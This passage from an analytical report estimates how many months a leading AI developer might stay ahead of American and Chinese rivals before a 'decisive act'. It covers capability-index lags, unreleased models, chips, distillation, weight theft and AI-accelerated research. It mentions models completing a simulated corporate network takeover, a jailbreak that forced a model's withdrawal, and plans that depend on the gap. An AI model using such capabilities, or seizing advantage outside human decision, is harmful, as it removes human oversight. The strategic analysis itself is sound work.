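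For example, xAI released Grok 4.6 on August 12, 2026, with a score of 156.2. OpenAI had first reached that level on February 5 with GPT-5.3 Codex, so looking back gives a lag of 6.2 months. The best model in August, Fable 5, was 6.3 points ahead, so dividing gives a lag of 5.4 months. The same calculations work for the other developers that were behind that month.

| Developer | Best model in August 2026 | Score | Lag by looking back | Lag by dividing |
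|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.3 months | 4.6 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.2 months | 5.4 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6.0 months | 6.3 months |

The methods agree fairly well here, but they don't always. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an average gap of eight points between open-weight and closed models and a lag of about four months, but dividing eight points by the usual pace of improvement gives a lag of almost seven months.

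The division method works only if a one-point difference means the same thing everywhere on the scale. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the spacing of ECI scores, like that of IQ scores, depends on modelling assumptions. That is a good reason to prefer looking back, which requires knowing only which of two models scored higher. But looking back depends on the dates of a few releases, so a tiny difference in score can change the answer by months.

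### How long leaders have stayed ahead

GPT-4 led the index for about a year. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive*, Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and the lead had changed hands 17 times in all by June 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks, and the second-longest, by OpenAI's o1, was just over three months.

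Those numbers make the race look closer than it was, because they count a company replacing its own model as a change of leader. In Epoch's data, eight of the 17 changes were from one OpenAI model to another. From September 12, 2024, to June 9, 2026, OpenAI led on all but 39 of 635 days, and Google led on those 39, first for 16 days and later for 23. On the other hand, four of the 17 new leaders beat the old record by less than one point, well within the uncertainty.

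The available lead depends on how long another company takes to match the leader's latest level, which the same data can show. Time in first place doesn't measure this, because a company that is always one month ahead of its nearest rival can lead for years.

| Leader | Released | First American rival to match its score | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 11.6 months |
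| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 3.4 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | 0.5 months |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 7.1 months |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 3.4 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 0.8 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 4.1 months |
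| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 1.5 months |

The median lead for all 16 leaders from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5.5 Pro is 90 days. If a decisive act had required one of these scores, the first developer to reach it would have had the lead shown in the table, at least judging by public models.

o3's seven-month lead is less certain than it looks. xAI released Grok 4 less than three months after o3, and it scored 146.9 to o3's 147.1. Raising the threshold from 146.9 to 147 would therefore have lengthened OpenAI's lead from under three months to seven. Grok 4's uncertainty interval is more than three points wide, so nobody could have distinguished between these two cases.

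### The autumn of 2026

The lead changed hands again in September, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Anthropic retook the lead on November 9 with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 173.4. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was then second at 169.8 (thezvi, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, and it and Fable 5.2 were the two models at the top of the index (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

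At 14 points a year, Fable 5.2's 3.6-point lead over Carbon equals about three months of progress. But the best score rose by more than seven points between early September and early November, a pace of about 40 points a year, and at that pace the lead is only about one month. Two months is too short to establish a new trend, and a model this good in November was barely within Epoch's projection. GPT-6.2 Astra has passed Carbon, so if it trails Fable 5.2 at all, the gap should be smaller than 3.6 points.

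Google's recovery shows how quickly these positions change. In August its best public model was about five months behind, but by November Google was competing for first place. Carbon's exact release date is uncertain. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates it to November 10, but Anthropic compared Fable 5.2 with Carbon on November 9.

Fable 5.2 also ranks near the top on other tests. It leads the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a rival to the ECI, with 65 points, although Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* notes that Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method.

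### Leaders at different things

One score per model hides large differences between kinds of work. In September GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall, but three points behind it on software engineering. At the usual pace, that is nearly two months ahead on one measure and two and a half months behind on the other. These are scores for GPT-6 Astra and two later models on individual benchmarks, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports them:

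| Benchmark | Claude 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (FrontierSWE v2) | 69.9% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 51.4% | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| Scientific research (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 74.6% | 68.1% | 64.8% |
| Controlling a simulated robot (RoboDojo) | 64.9% | 29.8% | not given |

Fable 5.1 had scored 27.6 per cent on the robot test, slightly below GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic went from just behind to far ahead on this skill with one release, and the skill could matter a great deal for a decisive act that needs machines.

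GPT-6.2 Astra did better than its predecessor. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked it first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance, but found it weak at software engineering. OpenAI also claims a 5.5-point lead over Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that the comparison isn't quite even, because OpenAI's score covers all 122 tasks and Anthropic's covers 113.

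Nobody knows which mix of skills a decisive act would require, so it is unclear which of these rankings would apply. A highly ranked model may still not be capable enough to carry one out. When Hong tried six models on real work from Epoch's staff, none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

A developer can lead in a single skill, such as cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether a model can complete the 32 steps needed to take over a simulated company network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first to complete them all, in the spring of 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so a few weeks later.

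That interval is the time between two tests, and each developer may have had the capability before its test. If Anthropic had been able to do this for two months before its test and OpenAI for two weeks, the real gap would be about six weeks longer than that interval. Luck also affects the results, since a model that succeeds in one attempt out of five may easily fail the first few times.

Epoch's table doesn't include Mythos Preview, so the index shows OpenAI in the lead that spring, even though Anthropic already had a model that was ahead on at least this test.

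### Models the public can't use

The available lead depends on when each developer has a model that can do the job, and the public sees that model only later. If "delay" means the time from a model first working inside the company to its release, then:

- true lead = public lead + leader's delay − rival's delay

The public lead equals the true lead only if both developers held their models back for the same length of time. Suppose the public lead is three months. If the leader held its model back for four months and the rival for one, the true lead is six months. If the leader waited one month and the rival four, the two were level.

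Developers rarely announce when they first used a model, but two cases from 2026 give a rough idea of the delay between first use and release. OpenAI had GPT-6.1 Astra at least seven weeks before it released GPT-6.2, so during that time it had a later version than the one it was selling. TecAdmin gives June 2026 as the end of the training data for Anthropic's Fable 5.2, so the finished model existed for at most about five months before its release, and probably much less. Earlier versions may have been useful sooner.

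If release delays range from one to five months, the true lead could be four months longer or shorter than the public one. That is more than the typical public lead, so release dates can't show which developer is ahead.

OpenAI uses its models before selling them. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, discusses the company's account of its internal use and its statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is its "first externally released model" at its High level for AI self-improvement. That wording leaves open whether an unreleased model reached that level earlier.

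A developer also knows much more about its own unreleased models than about anyone else's. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic has adapted the ECI for internal use and added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. The resulting scores aren't comparable with Epoch's. A developer deciding whether it has time for a decisive act would therefore have to estimate its rivals' position from their products and whatever else it can find out.

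Some models are public only in a restricted form. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organizations need Anthropic's approval to use Mythos. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. The developers themselves can use the unrestricted versions, so tests of the public ones can underrate both companies, possibly by different amounts.

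Comparing publicly available models can also understate what a developer has. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* recounts that the US government made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 three days after its release because of a jailbreak. OpenAI again had the best publicly available model that week, but Anthropic still had Fable 5.

When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons in 2026, it looked further behind than it was, because it still had the model and could keep learning from it. Pausing training for safety, as OpenAI did for 11 days that autumn, sets a company back unless it can make up the time later. Eleven days is about an eighth of a typical 90-day lead, but most of the 16-day lead that Google had in the spring of 2025.

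## The gap between American and Chinese models

The best Chinese models are probably six to eight months behind the best public American ones, which is at least twice the usual gap between the leading American developers. If the American government restrained its own companies, the gap with China would probably determine the available lead.

### Estimates from three months to a year

Epoch AI compared the two countries' best models on the ECI from 2023 to December 2025. Every model at the frontier was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months and was widest just before a Chinese model passed GPT-4 in May 2024. By December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which was then eight months old.

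By the same calculation, Epoch's newer scores put Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing company Moonshot, just under six months behind when it came out in January 2026, and Kimi K2.6 five months behind in April. The lag is shortest on the day of a release and grows until the next one.

Epoch AI has also compared closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed, so this is almost the same as comparing the two countries. From January to May 2026, open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months.

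The American government does its own testing at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and level on cyber tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

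The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has a shorter estimate. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro perform like closed models from four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. NDTV presents this as a general comparison, but The Decoder gives the figure in an article about cyber tests, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, so it may not apply to other work.

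Other estimates of the gap come with less explanation. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives three to 12 months. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months, based on dozens of tests. Tom's Hardware reports two more estimates, one from Mozilla for open-weight models and one from Epoch for GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and adds its own of up to nine months.

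| Source | Date | Measure | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | ECI | best Chinese and best American | 7 months (4–14) |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | ECI | best open-weight and best closed | 4 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | five fields, with some private tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5 | 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | overall capability | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
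| CAISI | July 2026 | cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, in NDTV | July 2026 | UK AISI's research | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and older closed models | 4–7 months |
| CNAS, in Huxiu | 2026 | general assessment | Chinese and American | 3–12 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | not given | open-weight and frontier | 3–6 months |
| Epoch, in Tom's Hardware | autumn 2026 | not given | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6–7 months |
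| 80,000 Hours | late 2026 | dozens of tests | best Chinese and best American | 6.5 months |
| Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | projection | Chinese and Western | up to 9 months |

CAISI's and Epoch's own figures deserve the most weight, because both organizations explain how they got them. The nine-month figure is closer to a forecast than a measurement. Tom's Hardware names no source for it and bases it on the assumption that new restrictions will slow Chinese developers. It may turn out to be right, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released much stronger models that autumn. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2.

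### What Chinese developers claim

Chinese developers put themselves much closer to the frontier. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months older. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 was also two months older. Moonshot considers Kimi K3, from July 2026, close to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*. Fable 5 had come out five weeks earlier.

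The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro got 97 per cent right and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 100. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can't train for a test they have never seen. CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in the result, but it committed to its tests before it knew the scores.

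CAISI also combines its tests into one scale, on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scores 1,260 and V4 Pro scores 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. It should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

CAISI agreed with Z.ai that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding. But it scored 42 per cent on PortBench, where Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 60 per cent.

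Kimi K3's results are the most uneven. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself had published, and Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. It also took first place on a leaderboard where people vote for the better web page. But it solved about 39 per cent of the problems on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, while some American models solved close to 90 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*.

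The official evaluation of Kimi K3, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers only cyber tasks and doesn't give a lag in months. It found Kimi K3 "significantly below" the most recent frontier models. In a simulated company network that Claude Mythos Preview had been the first to take over that spring, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten, while the best American models did so in six or seven.

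A Chinese model therefore managed this task at least once within a few months of the first American model, but couldn't yet do it reliably. Reliability matters more for a decisive act, which has to work the first time. A rival that only wants to disrupt the act might need just one success.

thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind and most likely six. Its preliminary, unofficial ECI score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend, so it was neither a breakthrough nor a setback.

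American developers also choose tests that flatter their models. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, tuning models for benchmarks is common across the industry, and many companies buy training data for the benchmarks they are behind on. It says GLM-5.3's scores are genuine but the model is probably narrower than its American competitors. The private tests suggest that such tuning flatters Chinese models more than American ones. The private tests are also the better guide here, because a decisive act would involve work that no developer had trained its model to do.

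### Why Epoch's four months is closer to six

The open-weight models in Epoch AI's index trailed by eight points, which is almost seven months of progress at 14 points a year, but Epoch puts the lag at four months. Most of the difference comes from how Epoch defines catching up. Because every score is uncertain, Epoch recalculates the index many times, each time with a random resample of the benchmark results. If an open-weight model beats an older closed model in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations, Epoch treats it as having caught up, even if its score is lower. If Epoch required the open-weight model to score higher than the closed one, the average lag would be six months.

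Kimi K2.6 is a good example. It came out on April 20, 2026, with a score of 151.6, and had not passed any of these models:

| Closed model | Score | Age when Kimi K2.6 came out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 | 5.0 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.2 | 4.3 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.9 | 2.4 months |

Kimi K2.6 was five months behind if matching an older American model requires scoring higher than it. If a score up to two points lower also counts as a match, Kimi K2.6 had matched Gemini 3 Pro and was 4.3 months behind. If a score up to three points lower counts, it had also matched GPT-5.2 Pro and was 2.4 months behind.

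The remaining difference, between six months and almost seven, arises because progress isn't perfectly even. An eight-point gap and a six-month lag imply a rate of 16 points a year, slightly higher than the long-run rate of 14.

Six months is the better estimate of the available lead, because a model that comes out ahead in only 5 per cent of the recalculations is very probably the weaker one. Even six months may be too low. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and that American developers don't always release their best models.

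The drop from seven months in one Epoch comparison to four in the other is therefore not evidence that China was catching up. In the seven-month average, scores count as equal only if they are within one point of each other. On the open-weight measure, the lag grew slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four in early 2026.

### A gap of 2.7 per cent

Researchers at Stanford put the American lead at 2.7 per cent and called the gap effectively closed. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence reached a similar figure in October 2026. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, about 3 per cent below the 83.4 scored by Anthropic's best model. The gap had been 15 per cent earlier in the year.

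These figures are compatible with a lag of several months, because a small percentage difference in scores can correspond to months of progress. On the ECI, a model 2.7 per cent below a score of 160 is 4.3 points behind, or almost four months. Epoch's eight-point gap, which is about six months, is 5 per cent of the same score. The percentages look small because the scores are far above zero, and even GPT-4 scored 126 in 2023.

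The zero point on such scales is often arbitrary, and moving it changes the size of a lead in percentage terms. On the web-page leaderboard, Kimi K3 has 1,679 points and Fable 5 has 1,631, a lead of 2.9 per cent. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would cut the lead to 1.8 per cent, though the votes would be the same. If the points work like chess ratings, voters should prefer Kimi K3's page to Fable 5's about 57 per cent of the time, with or without the extra points.

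Another problem is that some tests have a maximum score. Once the leader gets nearly everything right, its score can't rise much further, so the follower closes the gap even if the leader is moving ahead on harder work. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, was three points behind GPT-5.5 on competition mathematics but 34 behind on PortBench.

### Chips and rented computing

80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for AI as China. It may seem surprising that Chinese developers are only about half a year behind, but following takes much less computing power than leading. In Epoch's data, Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after it, and Moonshot trained it with about 9 per cent as much computing power. (Epoch calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative.)

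Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance organization GovAI, thinks that advanced chips and memory are what mainly limit Chinese developers. She considers several supposed Chinese advantages and finds that none would close the gap:

- China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run less efficient chips but doesn't make up for the advanced chips it lacks.
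- Chinese developers have talented staff but can't easily attract researchers from America, where salaries are about eight times as high. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
- Chinese-language pages make up only about 1.1 per cent of the web, so developers in both countries begin with largely the same text. Later training needs specialized data, and Chinese developers still buy some of theirs.

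American export controls restrict sales of the best chips to China, but Chinese companies have been able to rent them in data centres elsewhere in Asia. In late 2026 the US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on these rentals. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) has delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region now have excess capacity. If both reports are accurate, the new rules are working, at least for now.

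Such controls should widen the gap gradually. A developer that loses its rented chips still has its current models and everything it has learned, so the effect appears when its next model is late or weaker than planned. A leader that wanted a longer lead would need the controls in place well before the threshold.

China's own chips could eventually undo the effect. DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 can do 35 to 50 quadrillion. The Nvidia chip also has twice as much memory and moves data about five times as fast. China would need roughly 20 Huawei chips to match the calculation speed of one Nvidia chip, along with the factories to make them and the electricity to run them.

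Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence, by contrast, doubts that the controls are useful, because Chinese researchers have succeeded in adapting their models to domestic hardware. But his evidence is the 3 per cent gap on LiveBench, and a gap in scores is a poor measure of a lead in time. The controls might also have slowed China considerably without stopping it, and nobody can observe how far Chinese developers would have got with unlimited Nvidia chips.

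### Copying models and stealing them

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, records the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them. This is much easier than working out independently how to produce such good answers.

According to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of extracting Claude's capabilities through 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Investigators for the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms were helping to supply the data Chinese developers train on.

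Several leading Chinese developers deny relying on distillation. thezvi thinks it clearly contributed to Kimi K3 but was far from the whole explanation, since Moonshot had also built a much bigger model than before. That seems more plausible than distillation explaining everything or nothing, because distillation doesn't provide the chips or engineering skill needed to build a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

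American developers are making distillation harder. Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026, and developers increasingly hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful training material. DeepSeek is reportedly having trouble with this. The nine-month figure from Tom's Hardware depends on such defences succeeding, which would add at least three months to the lag that Mozilla estimated in September.

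Distillation has probably shortened the lag between public models. A developer can distil only a model it can query, so if the leader never releases its threshold system, rivals can learn from its earlier products but must make the remaining progress on their own. The leader's lead could then be longer than that lag.

Theft would have the opposite effect. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. A thief would still need enough chips to run it and wouldn't necessarily know how to build the next version, so the gap would probably open again later. But if a rival has a 10 per cent chance of stealing the threshold system soon after the leader trains it, there is a 10 per cent chance that the lead is close to zero, however far behind the rival's own models are.

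Published research reduces the gap more slowly because it also helps the leaders, though it helps followers more. Even when a developer doesn't publish a method, releasing a product that uses it shows rivals that the approach works. DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, only four months after OpenAI released its first ones. If American developers published less, the gap might widen, and they could still study the models that Chinese developers release openly.

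### Factories, copies and unreleased models

The lag between public models does not measure several things that affect a decisive act. For example, the true gap can be longer or shorter than the public one, depending on how long each developer keeps its models private before release.

The gap also depends on how many copies of a model a developer can run. With 16 times the computing power, American companies could do far more work with a model than Chinese companies could do with an equally good one. A Chinese developer that reached the threshold seven months after an American one might therefore still be able to accomplish less, though its system would already be dangerous.

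China has an advantage in physical production because it builds new factories much faster. Suppose an American developer reaches the threshold at month 0, a Chinese developer reaches it at month 7, and each then starts building a factory. If construction takes 9 months in China and 24 in the United States, the Chinese factory opens at month 16 and the American one at month 24. The American developer could shorten its wait by refitting an existing plant or starting construction before it reaches the threshold.

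China's electricity supply also matters more for factories than for training AI. Qian gives it less weight partly because industry uses almost two-thirds of it, but that industry is an advantage for a developer that needs steel, motors and gearboxes.

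## How faster AI research changes both sides

A leader that crosses the threshold has a system that may do research much faster than people can. That should shorten the required lead, since aligning and verifying the system is largely research. But the rival's research may also speed up, so the available lead can change too.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a survey takes ten hours, nine for calculations and one for a courier to deliver the results. If a computer does the calculations ten times faster, the whole job takes 1.9 hours, which is only about five times faster. Even if the calculations took no time, the job would still take an hour.

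Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a share *f* of the original time becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, then:

- new time = old time × (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)
- overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

As *s* grows, *f*/*s* shrinks towards zero, so the overall speed-up can never exceed 1 / (1 − *f*). In the example *f* is 0.9, so the limit is ten.

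Claude now writes code so quickly at Anthropic that human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

In the five-stage illustration, aligning and verifying take 13 of the 31 months if every stage runs in sequence. Making both ten times faster cuts the total to 19.3 months, and making them instantaneous would cut it to 18.

When stages overlap, a speed-up helps only if it shortens the critical path. In the 15-month schedule, aligning and verifying the system takes 11 months, while building the equipment takes 12 months over the same period. If the safety work runs ten times faster, it finishes in 1.1 months, but the equipment still isn't ready until month 12. The act and the start of enforcement take three more months, so the total stays at 15 months. In the 14-month schedule, building takes only one month, so the same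 speed-up cuts the total to 1.1 + 3 = 4.1 months.

| Speed of aligning and verifying | Total with 12 months of building | Total with 1 month of building |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 15 months | 14 months |
| 2 times faster | 15 months | 8.5 months |
| 3 times faster | 15 months | 6.7 months |
| 10 times faster | 15 months | 4.1 months |
| Instantaneous | 15 months | 4 months |

Each total excludes the month for the decision to act, which a faster AI won't shorten much if people want to make that decision themselves. A developer with 12 months of building ahead would do better to use its AI to speed up work on the factory. If the AI halved the building time as well as making the safety work ten times faster, the total would be nine months instead of 15.

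### Thinking and waiting

Aligning and verifying involve waiting for training runs and long trials, although the table treats them as pure mental work. Building includes design and planning, which AI could speed up. The next table uses invented shares to split each stage of the 15-month schedule into mental work and time spent on physical work or waiting, and makes only the mental work ten times faster.

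| Stage | Mental work | Physical or elapsed time | New duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Align | 7 months | 2 months | 2.7 months |
| Verify, after alignment | 1 month | 1 month | 1.1 months |
| Build | 3 months | 9 months | 9.3 months |
| Execute | 0.5 months | 1.5 months | 1.55 months |
| Start enforcement, after the act | 0.5 months | 0.5 months | 0.55 months |

The total falls from 15 months to 11.4 because the developer now designs and plans the factory faster. If building takes only a month, the total is 5.9 months instead of the 4.1 in the simpler calculation. If the mental work took no time, the two totals would still be 11 and 5 months.

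Better management and robots could also shorten the time physical work takes, though robot factories would multiply too slowly to help much within a lead of a few months.

### Six months or 21 points

Suppose a rival is six months behind and both developers gain 14 ECI points a year, so the gap is seven points. When the leader crosses the threshold, its system starts doing research and the leader's pace triples to 42 points a year. The rival's pace also triples when it crosses the same threshold.

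| Months after the leader crosses | Leader, relative to threshold | Rival, relative to threshold | Gap | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −7 | 7 points | 6 months |
| 6 | +21 | 0 | 21 points | 6 months |
| 12 | +42 | +21 | 21 points | 6 months |

The gap in points triples, but the rival still reaches every score six months after the leader. This holds however fast the leader's progress becomes, as long as each developer's pace depends only on how good its own models are, because the rival then follows the same path.

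The larger gap may still matter a great deal. If five points still roughly double the length of task a model can complete, a model seven points ahead of its rival can complete tasks 2.6 times as long, and a model 21 points ahead can complete tasks about 18 times as long.

The lead in months changes if something speeds up one developer more than the other, or speeds up both on the same date:

- Both developers triple their pace on the day the leader crosses the threshold, perhaps because the leader sells access to its AI researchers. The rival then covers the remaining seven points in two months instead of six.
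- The leader's pace triples 14 points before the threshold, and the rival's never does because it has too few chips for the experiments. The leader covers those 14 points in four months and the rival takes 12, so the available lead grows from six months to 14.

Speeding up research after crossing the threshold can't lengthen the leader's available lead, because the rival still has the same distance to cover. It can only help the leader finish its work sooner or become harder to resist. A speedup that begins before the threshold, and that rivals can't share, gives the leader more time.

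### Three feedback loops

AI can speed up its own development in several ways, some much slower than others. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a Forethought study, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops.

| Loop | What AI does | Main time lag | Chance of accelerating progress, with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | improves training methods, data and other software | about 3 months to train a new leading model | about 50% |
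| Chip technology | designs better chips | many months | about 75% |
| Chip production | builds more chips, using robots | years to build new chip factories | about 90% |

Progress accelerates if doubling the research put into a feedback loop more than doubles its output. The next doubling then arrives sooner because it has more than twice as much to draw on. For software, Davidson and a colleague estimated 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of research, but their range runs from 0.4 to 3.6, so progress could easily slow down instead. The estimates also leave out obstacles such as regulation and conflict.

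A six-month lead is long enough to train about two new leading models in succession, although fine-tuning an existing one is much quicker. Factories can start making a new chip design within weeks, but at recent growth rates they would need about a year to make as many AI chips as already exist. Building new chip factories would take far too long. A developer with a lead of months can therefore count only on the software loop.

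Davidson and colleagues think that an explosion driven by software alone would most likely start in the United States and favour whoever owns the chips and algorithms. If progress needed better chips too, it would also depend on countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. An explosion that needed all three loops might heavily involve China and the Gulf states, because they have strong industry and permissive rules. A slower explosion could therefore help a Chinese rival more than an American leader.

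The tripled pace in the example is close to one published estimate. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, Davidson thought in March 2025 that automating AI research would most likely fit three years of progress into one, and might fit in as many as ten. Some people expect the fastest phase to last 3 to 12 months. Others, often economists, expect chips and robots to drive a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years.

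### How much faster research already goes

AI developers use AI heavily in their own research. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced several ways to track this. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude leads when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. It at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but wasn't fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

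The median OpenAI researcher's spending on coding agents rose just as sharply, from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August, according to a company chart that Willison (2026) discusses.

Heavy use of AI doesn't establish how much faster the research goes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic suspects this is also somewhat too high.

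The best evidence on overall speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to three times, and says AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. The change isn't obvious from public models alone, but it is clearer when the comparison includes models that Anthropic hasn't released.

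Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers, which is understandable if it hopes to keep its lead. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic had not announced a sustained doubling in the pace of progress by early November. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi. Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research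 right now* that she thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

### Why researchers must be ten times faster

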